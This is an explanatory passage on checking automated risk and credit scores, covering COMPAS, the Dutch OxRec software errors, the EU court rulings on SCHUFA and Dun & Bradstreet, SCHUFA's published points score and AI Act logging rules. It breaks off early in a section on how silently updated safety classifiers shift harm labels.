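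They got around some of these gaps by looking at the lowest scores. A person with no criminal history before the current arrest, and the lowest possible value on every subscale, should have the lowest raw score for their age. If the guide's formula is right, these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age, but in the Broward data the line bends.

Rudin, Wang and Coker's 2018 preprint of the same paper estimates how the general raw score falls with age. Each additional year lowers the score by 0.056 up to the age of about 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that. Ten years therefore lower the score by 0.56 between the ages of 20 and 30, but by only 0.21 between 55 and 65.

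This matters for ProPublica's further claim that black defendants received higher scores even after adjustment for criminal history and sex. Rudin and colleagues argue that this conclusion is invalid because the journalists' statistical model assumed the wrong relationship between age and score. In their own analysis, COMPAS did not necessarily depend on race except through age and criminal history. This criticism does not affect the false positive rates in the table. They also report that a model using only age is as "unfair" as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

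The researchers could not determine how much criminal history affects the score. It seemed to have less influence than they expected, but the missing answers or faulty records could have hidden its effect. Even the age curve depends on the assumption that, at most ages, the sample includes someone with the lowest possible value on every subscale. They could only partly test this assumption, and they acknowledge that only COMPAS's designers could confirm it.

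Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe that the guide's formula was an informal description for practitioners, and that details such as how the model transforms its variables were beyond the guide's scope. In their response, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that the score may indeed depend on age nonlinearly, though Northpointe did not provide the function.

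Northpointe also pointed out that COMPAS uses arrests, whereas the researchers had counted charges. When the researchers switched to arrests, the relationship with criminal history became somewhat clearer, but they still lacked the data on work, education and substance abuse.

The company had a stronger case on the number of inputs the model uses. equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, a reply to a 2018 study, states that most of the 137 items in the COMPAS questionnaire concern a person's needs and are not used to predict risk. Critics often describe COMPAS as using all 137. Rudin and colleagues later agreed that the violence score uses at most 26.

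### Errors in individual scores

Rudin and colleagues cite documented cases in which wrong criminal records led to wrong COMPAS scores, and the people affected had no way to correct them after a decision had been made. In the Broward data, they also found many people with long criminal histories and low scores. Some of these scores may be wrong because of typing errors or faulty calculations, while others may be correct and the public records or the researchers' expectations wrong.

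The paper's summary says that COMPAS scores "may often be miscomputed", which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports. Without the answers that staff entered and the program that processed them, most of the suspicious cases are undecidable under Zhao's scheme. Even a perfect recomputation would miss some errors, such as using a score for the wrong purpose. According to the rejoinder, officials in Broward County used a score meant for parole to make pretrial release decisions.

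Publishing the formula improves the chance of finding input errors, especially when the formula is short enough to work through by hand, but it does not prevent them. Rudin and colleagues mention a transparent scoring system in which an input error contributed to the release of a man who then committed a murder while on bail.

### What a defendant would need

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include companies, universities and campaign groups, has proposed a standard for such tools. Its *Requirement 9* calls for an audit trail of the information used in each person's assessment, open to the defendant, the defence lawyer and the judge. Nobody should be able to alter the trail later, and an auditor should be able to use it to reproduce the risk calculation. Defendants should be able to challenge both the inputs and the resulting classification.

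The proposal also addresses deliberate errors. Researchers have described court clerks who change the inputs until a tool returns the score they think a defendant deserves. As with the clerk's typing error in the loan example, recomputing the score would not reveal the change. Loomis could check the answers on his list of 21 questions, but he could not get the calculation repeated.

In Northpointe's response to Rudin and colleagues, Jackson and Mendoza wrote that every agency using the tools "already has full access" to the risk variables, logic and scoring processes. If so, a corrections department could rerun a disputed score for a court without publishing the formula. Rudin and colleagues replied that the person being scored does not have this access.

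Their rejoinder also reported that in March 2020, Northpointe was trying to make its model public under a patent, which would let it disclose the formula and still stop competitors from copying it. Defendants could then recompute their raw scores, but they would still need data on the population COMPAS compares them with to confirm their scores on the one-to-ten scale.

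## OxRec, a published formula that was computed wrongly for seven years

OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool, estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime. Its formula is public, unlike COMPAS's. The Dutch probation service began using it in 2018, but made mistakes when it built the formula into its own software. Nobody noticed the mistakes until an audit in 2025. The fullest account is *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), which the Dutch Justice and Security Inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) published on 12 February 2026.

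### From thirteen answers to a category

In *The prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, Fazel, Chang and colleagues (2016) fitted the first OxRec model to 37,100 people released from Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. They used Cox regression, which estimates how much each characteristic raises or lowers the rate of an event, in this case a new conviction.

The Dutch version uses thirteen characteristics: sex, age, time in prison, whether the current offence was violent, earlier violent offences, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Each answer has a weight, and the weights are added into a total. For violent reoffending, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A formula then turns the total into the probability of a new offence within one or two years, with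 separate results for violent offences and for any offence.

The Dutch formulas come from Fazel, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in prisoners and individuals on probation*, who tested the Swedish model on 15,401 Dutch people assessed in 2011 and 2012. It predicted far too many new offences. Within two years 44 percent of the Dutch prisoners had reoffended, compared with 59 percent of the Swedish ones. The researchers kept the Swedish weights but adjusted the rest of the formula, once for prisoners and once for people on probation who had not been in prison. For any new offence within two years, the results are:

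risk for prisoners = 1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × (total − 0.0392))

risk for non-prisoners = 1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × (total − 0.0392))

0.4450 is the estimated probability that a prisoner whose inner bracket adds up to zero will stay free of new offences for two years. A higher total raises the exponent, which lowers that probability and raises the risk. The 0.0392 replaces a question about migration background, which the probation service left out because treating people differently by ethnicity would breach the Dutch constitution. Everyone gets 30.75 percent of the Swedish weight for immigrants, because that share of the Swedish prisoners were immigrants.

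For offences of any kind, a two-year risk below 30 percent counts as low, 30 to 50 percent as medium, and above 50 percent as high. For violent offences, the boundaries are 10 and 30 percent.

### How the score reaches a judge

Three organisations carry out probation work in the Netherlands. They advise prosecutors and judges on a person's circumstances, the risk of reoffending, and conditions such as treatment or a ban on visiting certain places. A probation worker gathers information on nine areas of the person's life and then fills in OxRec. The software shows the result and immediately prompts the worker to enter their own final judgement.

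Workers may depart from the score if they give reasons. In 2023 and 2024 the service used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year, and the worker's judgement matched the score in 78 percent of cases. The inspectorate could not tell how often workers would have reached the same judgement without OxRec. The software automatically copies the percentage and the category into the report for the court. The inspectorate found 97 published judgments that mention OxRec.

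A training podcast told workers that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. It also suggested that workers who thought a "low" score should be "medium" could check whether the percentage was only one or two points below the boundary, but the software's errors were often larger than that.

### Three faults in the software

The inspectorate compared the service's program with the published formulas. It found three faults, and the version history showed that all of them dated from 2018.

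1. The program had swapped the formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners. This made the risk too low for prisoners and too high for non-prisoners.
2. It treated anyone who had spent less than six months in prison as a non-prisoner. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoner formula, which was the right one for them. The first two faults cancelled out.
3. It used the wrong weight for drug misuse when predicting offences of any kind, 0.512 instead of 0.571. This made the risk too low for people who misused drugs.

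Consider an invented man who leaves prison after eight months and misuses drugs. His other answers add up to −0.4. (The example ignores the weight for time in prison, which only the prisoner formula uses.) His total should be −0.4 + 0.571 = 0.171, and the correct calculation is

1 − 0.4450^exp(0.8604 × 0.132) = 1 − 0.4450^1.120 = 60 percent.

The software gives him a total of −0.4 + 0.512 = 0.112 and puts it into the wrong formula:

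1 − 0.5612^exp(0.7741 × 0.073) = 1 − 0.5612^1.058 = 46 percent.

The court therefore reads "medium" instead of "high". The same answers produce different errors if he spent less time in prison or none.

| Time in prison | Correct result | Software's result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight months | 60 percent, high | 46 percent, medium |
| Four months | 60 percent, high | 58 percent, high |
| None | 47 percent, medium | 58 percent, high |

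### Testing every possible person

To estimate the overall effect, the inspectorate generated every possible combination of OxRec's inputs, more than 2.9 million. It calculated the risk for each twice, once as the developers intended and once as the service's software did, and compared the resulting risk categories.

| Software's category | Any offence | Violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8 percent | 94.2 percent |
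| Too low | 14.4 percent | 4.2 percent |
| Too high | 6.7 percent | 1.7 percent |

For offences of any kind, the software put about 21 percent of combinations in the wrong category, and roughly two-thirds of those belonged in a higher one. It underestimated the risk in 75 percent of combinations, by 4.9 percentage points on average. Where it overestimated, the average error was 6.2 points. Errors for violent offences averaged about one point, because the two formulas for violence are more alike.

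This kind of audit needs no personal data and covers rare combinations that a sample of real cases might miss. But it gives every combination equal weight, however few people it describes. If the list includes severe mental illness, such as psychosis, as a yes-or-no input, half of the combinations have that illness, but only 3 percent of the Swedish prisoners had such a diagnosis. Time in prison has four bands, so the shortest covers a quarter of the combinations with a prison term. In the Dutch sample, 76 percent of prisoners had served less than six months, and for them the swap made no difference. The share of real people in the wrong category could therefore be quite different from the 21 percent of possible inputs.

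Even the direction of the error is uncertain. The swap overstated risk for non-prisoners, who made up 41 percent of the sample that Fazel and colleagues used, and understated it for prisoners who had served six months or more, who made up only 13 percent. If the service's later cases were similar, the swap raised many more scores than it lowered. The wrong drug weight lowered scores, but by only two points in the example.

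The simulation also covers more than the three faults. The inspectorate's "correct" version includes migration background and severe mental illness, two characteristics from the Swedish model that the service left out. But the published Dutch formulas also omit migration background, and those for violent offences omit severe mental illness. Part of the measured error is therefore a departure from the original design, and the service could not lawfully have asked about migration background. The inspectorate's statement that OxRec never made a correct prediction also depends on counting these omissions as errors. By the published Dutch formula alone, OxRec gave the right figure for offences of any kind for someone who had spent four months in prison and did not misuse drugs.

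News reports gave a higher number. Security Management's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, which follows the inspectorate's announcement, says the service misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its advice, and Metro's *Algoritme schatte de kans dat veroordeelden opnieuw de fout ingaan* (2026) gives the same fraction. That fraction does not appear in the report itself. It may be 21 percent rounded up. It could also be the share of combinations with at least one wrong category, which must lie between 21 and 27 percent, depending on how much the errors for violence overlap with the others. In either case, "advice" is the wrong word, because the simulation counted combinations of inputs rather than actual advice.

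### Why publication did not expose the faults

Anyone with a person's thirteen answers could have put them into the published formula and compared the result with the percentage in the court report. Houston's teachers could not check their scores this way. A single calculation for someone like the man in the example would have shown a gap of 14 points.

Probation workers were best placed to do this but had little reason to try. The software did not show them the weights, so they could not see which answers had raised or lowered a score. In 2020, when the formulas had already been swapped for two years, the responsible minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, in written answers that the model was transparent and clear to probation workers. He was referring to its output, which gave percentages for each type of offence and period.

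The scientific validation could not have caught the problem either. Fazel and colleagues tested the formula with their own calculations on data from 2011 and 2012, years before the service began using its program, which somebody else wrote. Their study supported the formula but provided no evidence that the program computed it correctly.

That left the service itself to catch the faults, but the inspectorate found that it had too few software tests to do so, no clear policy for validating the tool, and no person or committee in charge of it. As a basic test, the service could have invented a few people, calculated their risks by hand from the published formula, and compared the results with the program's. It could also have checked its predictions against later convictions. Non-prisoners would probably have reoffended much less often than predicted, which would have pointed to the swap.

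The Dutch service, unlike the lender in the loan example, had kept its version history, so the inspectorate could establish what the faults were and when they began.

### Complaints about the formula itself

The inspectorate's other objections concern validity, and correcting the software would not settle them. OxRec's weights come from data on Swedish prisoners released more than sixteen years ago. In 2025 the service was applying them to Dutch people, some of whom had never been in prison or were still only suspects. The service also defines eleven of the thirteen characteristics differently. For example, it counts volunteering and caring for children as having a job, while the Swedish data counted only paid work.

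These differences may have made the predictions worse. Researchers often measure a risk score by the probability that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender, where 0.5 is no better than chance. OxRec's figure for violent offences was about 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 among Dutch prisoners. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) found 0.71 in a sample of 1,770 people. The English result suggests that the model can work moderately well outside Sweden, but it doesn't show whether Dutch software applied it correctly.

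Leaving out severe mental illness is a separate design fault. Scores are calculated as if nobody had such a condition, so they underestimate the risk for those who do. The inspectorate accepts this when researchers study a whole population, but not when a worker assesses one person. It says the service should have re-estimated all the weights after removing a characteristic, because each weight depends on the others.

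Two of the remaining inputs, neighbourhood score and income, may lead to discrimination. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights regards both as likely stand-ins for race or nationality, and allows them only under strict conditions, including that they substantially improve the predictions. Law professor Gijs van Dijck raised the issue of neighbourhoods in 2020, and the service replied that the neighbourhood score changed results by only 0 to 2 percent on average. The inspectorate used this reply to argue that an input with so little effect probably does not improve the predictions substantially. Nobody had compared OxRec's performance with and without the two inputs.

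### Is OxRec an AI system?

The probation service told the inspectorate that OxRec falls outside the EU's AI Act because it does not keep learning while in use. The inspectorate disagreed. Under the Act's definition, an AI system "may" adapt after deployment but does not have to, though it must infer from its inputs how to produce an output. The inspectorate argues that OxRec meets this requirement because its weights were learned from Swedish data by supervised machine learning, which fits a model to examples with known outcomes.

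On this reading, a program's classification depends on where its weights came from, regardless of its complexity. For men suspected or convicted of sexual offences, the service also uses three tools that add up whole-number points. The inspectorate does not consider these tools AI systems, because people devised their scoring rules.

The inspectorate concluded that OxRec does not fall under the Act's ban on predicting crimes from profiling, because the ban covers predictions based solely on profiling and a probation worker makes the final assessment. It therefore classed OxRec as a high-risk system. As an existing system, OxRec would have to meet most of the requirements, including those on logging, by 2 August 2030.

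The chair of the Dutch data protection authority has also cited OxRec as an example of an AI system, according to *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, an article in a Dutch law journal. The government has not taken a side, but wrote in its response to the inspectorate that the service will investigate, for each of its algorithms, whether the Act applies.

### The replies and the unexamined cases

NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) quotes Seena Fazel, the Oxford psychiatrist who led OxRec's development, as saying that the flawed predictions came from the local software and that the original developers had no part in it. The inspectorate's evidence supports him on the three coding faults, but the omitted characteristics are missing from his team's own Dutch formulas. Fazel noted that severe mental illness affects no more than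 3 percent of people in comparable samples.

He also rejected the claim that the tool relies on old Swedish data, because his team had revised it for the Netherlands. Both sides are partly right, since the Dutch data determined the overall level of risk and a single multiplier for the total, but the relative weights of the answers still came from the Swedish data.

Fazel's team ran a simulation of 100,000 people and found an average difference in predicted risk of about 1 percent. NL Times does not report which type of offence this covers. If it covers violence, it is close to the inspectorate's average error of about 0.9 points. If it covers offences of any kind, the two simulations differ considerably, perhaps because Fazel's used a more realistic mix of people. An average also hides errors in opposite directions and cannot show how many people changed category.

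The inspectorate had warned the probation organisations in July 2025, and the service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn. It suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), workers now rely on structured professional judgement, with a colleague's review as one possible check. The service plans to verify the whole program before using it again.

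In March, a new state secretary, Van Bruggen (2026), answered further questions in *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS)* and confirmed that the service had used OxRec since 2018. Answering another set of questions from the Tweede Kamer, the government said that neighbourhood, income and education correlate with reoffending, and that the service was still investigating possible discrimination. A correlation alone would not meet the human rights institute's conditions. The ministry expected to report to parliament again in autumn 2026.

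The inspectorate did not examine how the errors affected probation workers' advice, or how prosecutors and judges used that advice. The ministry says it is too late to find out, because nobody can reconstruct what a probation worker would have concluded from a different score. That is a fair point about the advice, but the scores are easier to check. The inspectorate noted that the service could have retrained OxRec on data collected since 2018, which suggests that it kept many of the answers. Putting those answers through the correct formula would show which people had received the wrong category, and their lawyers could then ask whether the error had affected their cases.

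## Credit scores in Europe and the right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to ask a company that scored them how it reached the result. Neither Houston's teachers nor Eric Loomis had this right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law at the request of national courts, has ruled twice on what it means for credit scores. The explanation this right requires can help people find wrong data about themselves, but it is much less useful against a wrong weight or a faulty program.

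### When a score is itself a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. If a company does make such a decision, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Credit agencies seemed to fall outside both articles, because an agency could argue that it only calculates the score and the bank makes the decision on the loan.

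SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, took this position against a woman called OQ in the court papers. A lender had refused her a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her its data on her and to erase some entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected the complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could count as a decision.

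Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that this was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges went through three conditions:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
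3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases.

Producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it. The CJEU reasoned that otherwise an applicant could be unable to get an explanation from either company. She could not demand one from the agency, because it would have made no decision, and the bank generally could not give her one, because it does not know how the agency calculated the score.

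The ruling also makes such scoring unlawful unless the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that Germany's existing statute qualified as such a law, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. According to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act will give scoring its first comprehensive legal basis from November 2026.

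One problem with the test is that an agency's duties depend on how others use its score. Suppose one bank refuses everyone below a fixed score, while another weighs the same score against salary and savings. The ruling clearly covers the first bank's applicants. Whether it covers the second bank's applicants depends on how heavily the bank relies on the score, and the judgment sets no threshold. The argument that a score is "only one factor", familiar from Houston and Wisconsin, may therefore still work in some cases.

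### A refused phone contract

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. An automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The company challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more than it already had.

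On 23 October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", which did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The decision became final, but the agency sent her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought the agency had already done enough. CK then took the city to the Administrative Court in Vienna.

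CK had good reason to distrust the explanation she had received. The information the agency gave her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good, yet the assessment for the phone company had led it to refuse her a €10 contract.

The Viennese court appointed an expert to work out what CK would need. His or her list closely resembles the materials for recomputing the loan score:

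- the personal data that went into the calculation, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data receive the same value.

To let CK verify this information, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. These scores would show whether the agency had applied the rule consistently, but they are other people's personal data. The Viennese court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required the agency to provide, and whether the information had to be detailed enough for CK to verify that it was true.

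### What the company must explain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that a person in CK's position can require the company to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, easy to access and in plain language, and must let her understand which of her data the company used. A company cannot avoid this duty by saying its system is complicated.

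The agency does not meet its duty to explain by sending the applicant a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The national court may instead accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might tell an applicant that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for a year longer.

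Besides this explanation, CK has a right under Article 15 to a copy of her data, so she can check that it is correct. If the agency never gave her the assessment it made for the phone company, she can ask for that too. If the assessment's result differs from what the agency told her, the agency has to explain the difference.

The CJEU objected to formulas because a layperson may not understand them, but the expert wanted the formula in order to check the calculation, which a statistician could do for CK. The judgment does not prevent a company from disclosing its formula along with the explanation, but it doesn't clearly require this. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list or say that CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation.

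Two weeks after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association to inform it of the ruling.

### Who weighs the trade secret

EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known in the relevant trade, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula can easily meet this definition. Austrian law, as a rule, denied people access to their data whenever this would compromise a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion, because a member state may not decide in advance whether the right of access or the trade secret prevails.

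A company that claims secrecy must now give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to know. The authority or court may then disclose all, some or none of the protected details, but it cannot leave the person with no information at all. The same procedure applies if the information includes other people's data.

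In Houston, the judge had let SAS keep its formula secret and objected to the district's use of the scores. Under the European procedure, an official at least sees the formula and could recompute the score, but the official's task under the judgment is to decide how much the applicant may see. The Viennese court had also asked whether the authority or court should itself check the accuracy of the company's information, and the CJEU gave no direct answer. A data protection authority can use its general investigative powers to obtain whatever it needs for such a check, but it may not have the time or expertise.

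Under EU trade secrets law, courts hearing lawsuits over stolen secrets can restrict a document to a small group, which must include at least one person from each side and their lawyers. If a court did the same in a scoring dispute, CK's lawyer could have the score recalculated without the formula becoming public.

### Testing the ruling on an invented applicant

Suppose Lena, an invented applicant, has the same record as the applicant in the loan example, but the lender now keeps its formula secret. A clerk again enters three missed payments instead of two, so her score is 43 instead of 33 and the lender refuses the loan. An explanation that meets the judgment's requirements, together with the data Lena can request, might read:

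> We refused your loan because your automated score was 43, and we refuse anyone who scores 40 or more. We used three facts about you: 3 missed payments in the last two years, debts equal to 50 percent of your yearly income, and 6 full years in your current job. Missed payments and debts raise the score, while years in your job lower it. With 2 missed payments instead of 3, your score would have been 33 and we would have granted the loan.

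Lena knows she missed only two payments, so she finds the mistake at once. She also learns from the last sentence that correcting it would get her the loan. The lender's letter in the original example included neither figure.

If the clerk enters the correct data but the program multiplies missed payments by 15 instead of 10, the score is again 43, because 30 + 25 − 12 = 43. The letter correctly lists 2 missed payments and gives 28 as the score Lena would have had with only 1. She can work out that a missed payment adds 15 points, but she has no reason to think it should add 10.

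In a third version, the weights are right but the program never counts more than one year in the job. The score is again 43, because 20 + 25 − 2 = 43. Lena would notice a problem only if the lender told her how more years in her job would change her score. The statement "With 10 years in your job, your score would still have been 43" contradicts the claim that years in the job lower the score. A lender that reports the effect of changing each input therefore gives the applicant a better chance of finding a fault than one that reports the effect of changing a single input.

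| Fault | Can Lena find it from the letter? | Can she find it with the expert's list? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong input: 3 missed payments instead of 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong weight: 15 instead of 10 | No | Only if the lender discloses the formula it meant to use |
| Wrong calculation: at most one year in the job counts | Only if the letter varies the years in the job | Yes |

The expert's list would reveal the cap on years, because the lender would have to disclose that all jobs lasting a year or more receive the same value. But the list might not reveal the wrong weight. If the lender copies its formula from the faulty program, the formula will contain the wrong weight of 15, and Lena's own calculation will give 43. Other applicants' scores would not help her either if the program used the same wrong weight for everyone. To detect the error, she needs a formula that the lender committed to before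 it scored her.

### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA now publishes something close to that. According to *The new SCHUFA score*, a customer guide from the bank BBVA, the agency introduced a new consumer score on 17 March 2026. SCHUFA states that the score has twelve criteria and a scale from 100 to 999, and that people can add up the points themselves. Unlike in the loan example, a higher score is better. Consumers and companies used to see different scores but now see the same one.

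SCHUFA's pages on individual criteria explain how people get the points. Of the five criteria in the table below, the one worth the most points concerns payment defaults, debts that someone did not pay despite repeated reminders. A person with no defaults gets 264 points. According to SCHUFA, someone who has just settled a default gets 100, which rises to 135 after one year and 152 after two. After three years, SCHUFA deletes a settled default that a company reported.

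A hypothetical woman has never defaulted. She has had the same credit card for 16 years and the same bank account, with an overdraft, for 22. She has not applied for a new account or card in the past year, but she moved house three months ago.

| Criterion | Possible points | Her points |
|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100 to 264 | 264 (none) |
| Inquiries and new contracts for current accounts and credit cards in the past 12 months | 0 (three or more) to 117 (none) | 117 |
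| Time at current address | 0 (up to 7 months) to 94 (20 years or more) | 0 |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0 (under 6 months) to 81 (15 years or more) | 81 |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0 (under 3 months) to 69 (20 years or more) | 69 |
| Total for these five criteria | 100 to 625 | 531 |

To get her full score, she would add her points for the other seven criteria. Expatica, a guide for people living abroad, mentions recent instalment loans, current loans and the time left to repay them among the factors. If 999 is the sum of all the maximum points, the other seven criteria are together worth up to 374 points.

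She can use the points to look for all three of Lena's faults. If she has lived at her address for 20 years but SCHUFA has mistakenly recorded a recent move, she will see a zero in that row instead of 94 points. If SCHUFA's program gives her 60 points for a 16-year-old card, she can see from the published rule that it should be 81. She can also add up the points for the twelve criteria to check that they match her score.

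A few gaps remain. SCHUFA explains on the same page that an inquiry from a debt collector also lowers the score for twelve months, but doesn't say by how much. People with an unpaid default get no score, and SCHUFA only tells companies that ask about them that a default exists. Banks also use information besides the score, so a correct sum doesn't explain why a bank refused a loan.

### Complaints about the new score

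SCHUFA calls its product the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks. vzbv, which is more critical, evaluated complaints that people brought to consumer advice centres between March and May 2026. Advisers recorded these cases because they were especially striking, so the sample doesn't show how common the problems are.

Several people's ratings fell when the new system started, although their finances had not changed. One person's score had risen under the old system and fell sharply a day later under the new one. SCHUFA has said that the two scores are not directly comparable, but this doesn't explain to someone why their rating fell from "excellent" to "acceptable". The published points explain the new score, but explaining the fall would also require the old formula.

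Other complaints concern what the score measures. One man, who had more than €300,000 in available funds and no debts, scored 695. This may well be the correct total, because none of the five criteria in the table rewards savings. A 22-year-old objected that the score treated the normal circumstances of someone his age as risks. Others could not see why changing banks to avoid fees should count against them. SCHUFA defends the address criterion by saying that, statistically, people who moved recently are more likely to get into payment difficulties. Even if this is true, marking down a particular person for moving may still be unfair. vzbv wants lawmakers to clarify how people can be protected from such criteria.

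In one complaint, a man thought SCHUFA had the wrong date for his address. The agency would correct it only if he provided an official certificate of registration, which he would have to pay for, and it did not tell him where it had got the date. Another person asked SCHUFA to review a score and was told only that it was correct and could not be changed. Publishing the points helps people find errors, but they still depend on SCHUFA to correct them.

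### Logs and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. Usually, a credit agency would be the provider and a bank would be the deployer.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the product once it is on the market, and monitoring how deployers operate it. These purposes do not include recomputing a disputed score. For remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd, the article lists minimum log contents, including the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for credit scores. A log that recorded only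 times, error messages and version changes might therefore comply but be useless to Lena.

Articles 19 and 26(6) require providers and deployers, respectively, to keep these logs as far as the logs are under their control. They must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law requires, so they may have to keep them longer.

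Article 86 of the AI Act lets a person demand an explanation from the deployer when a decision based on a high-risk system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where EU law does not already provide it, so it matters most when a human makes the final decision and Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply. However, the person has to ask the bank, which may not know how the agency calculated the score, a problem the CJEU identified in the SCHUFA case.

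These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU then passed the Digital Omnibus, which postpones parts of the AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law took effect on 27 July 2026 and gives two new dates for high-risk duties, 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and the second to AI in regulated products such as machinery. The start date of Article 86 is less clear, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed duties. But it only concerns high-risk systems, so it may have little effect before December 2027.

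If a private company's system is already in use when the high-risk rules start to apply, the rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. SCHUFA's new score could therefore remain outside these rules for years. To be covered, the score would also have to count as an AI system. On the Dutch inspectorate's reading of the Act, that depends on whether SCHUFA used machine learning to derive the points from data.

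### How long a record has to last

Six months is very short for a legal dispute. CK's case took five years and four months to get from the Austrian court's decision in October 2019 to the CJEU's judgment in February 2025, and it then had to go back to Vienna. The refusal came even before the 2019 decision. If the agency had made a log entry on the day of that decision and deleted it after six months, the entry would have been gone by late April 2020, almost two years before the Viennese court referred the case to the CJEU.

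In the German case, SCHUFA told the CJEU that it had already erased the disputed score, and cited this as one reason the court should not hear the case. OQ had asked for data to be erased, so the agency was not necessarily hiding anything. But for anyone who wants to check a score, it is safer to get a copy of the data behind it before asking for its deletion. The GDPR also lets people ask a company to keep data they need for a legal claim, if they ask before it is deleted.

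For someone to recompute Lena's score later, the log would have to record her inputs, the program's version and settings, and the result, and the lender would have to keep a working copy of that version. Article 18 of the AI Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for ten years, but a description of the system's design might not reveal a programming error such as the cap on years in the job.

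Checking an old SCHUFA score requires a record of the data from the day it was calculated, even though the score's points are public. Several criteria change simply because time passes, and SCHUFA deletes a debt collector's inquiry after exactly twelve months. Someone checking a score from 13 months ago may find that a new copy of their data no longer contains an inquiry that lowered the score. The total they calculate would then differ from the old score even if SCHUFA had calculated it correctly.

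## Safety classifiers that change while keeping their name

Safety classifiers are models that label text or behaviour as harmful or acceptable. Many run on a company's own servers, and the company can install a new model without changing the name or the address that users send their texts to. Researchers who check old scores usually still have the texts but no longer have the model that scored them. Someone checking an old SCHUFA score may have the opposite problem, with the formula intact but the data gone.

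### From a text to a label

A typical classifier reads a text and returns a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means the text is more likely to be harmful. The user chooses a threshold, such as 0.5, and labels every text that scores above it as harmful. A website can use these labels to decide which comments to hide or send to a moderator. Researchers can use them to test a language model by collecting its replies to a set of prompts and reporting the share labeled harmful.

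A small shift in the scores can change that share a lot. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 replies from each of two models, A and B. Later, the classifier's owner installs a version that scores every text 0.05 lower.

| Old score | A's replies | B's replies | Old label | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 or less | 760 | 850 | Harmless | Harmless |
| Above 0.50, up to 0.55 | 160 | 10 | Harmful | Harmless |
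| Above 0.55 | 80 | 140 | Harmful | Harmful |

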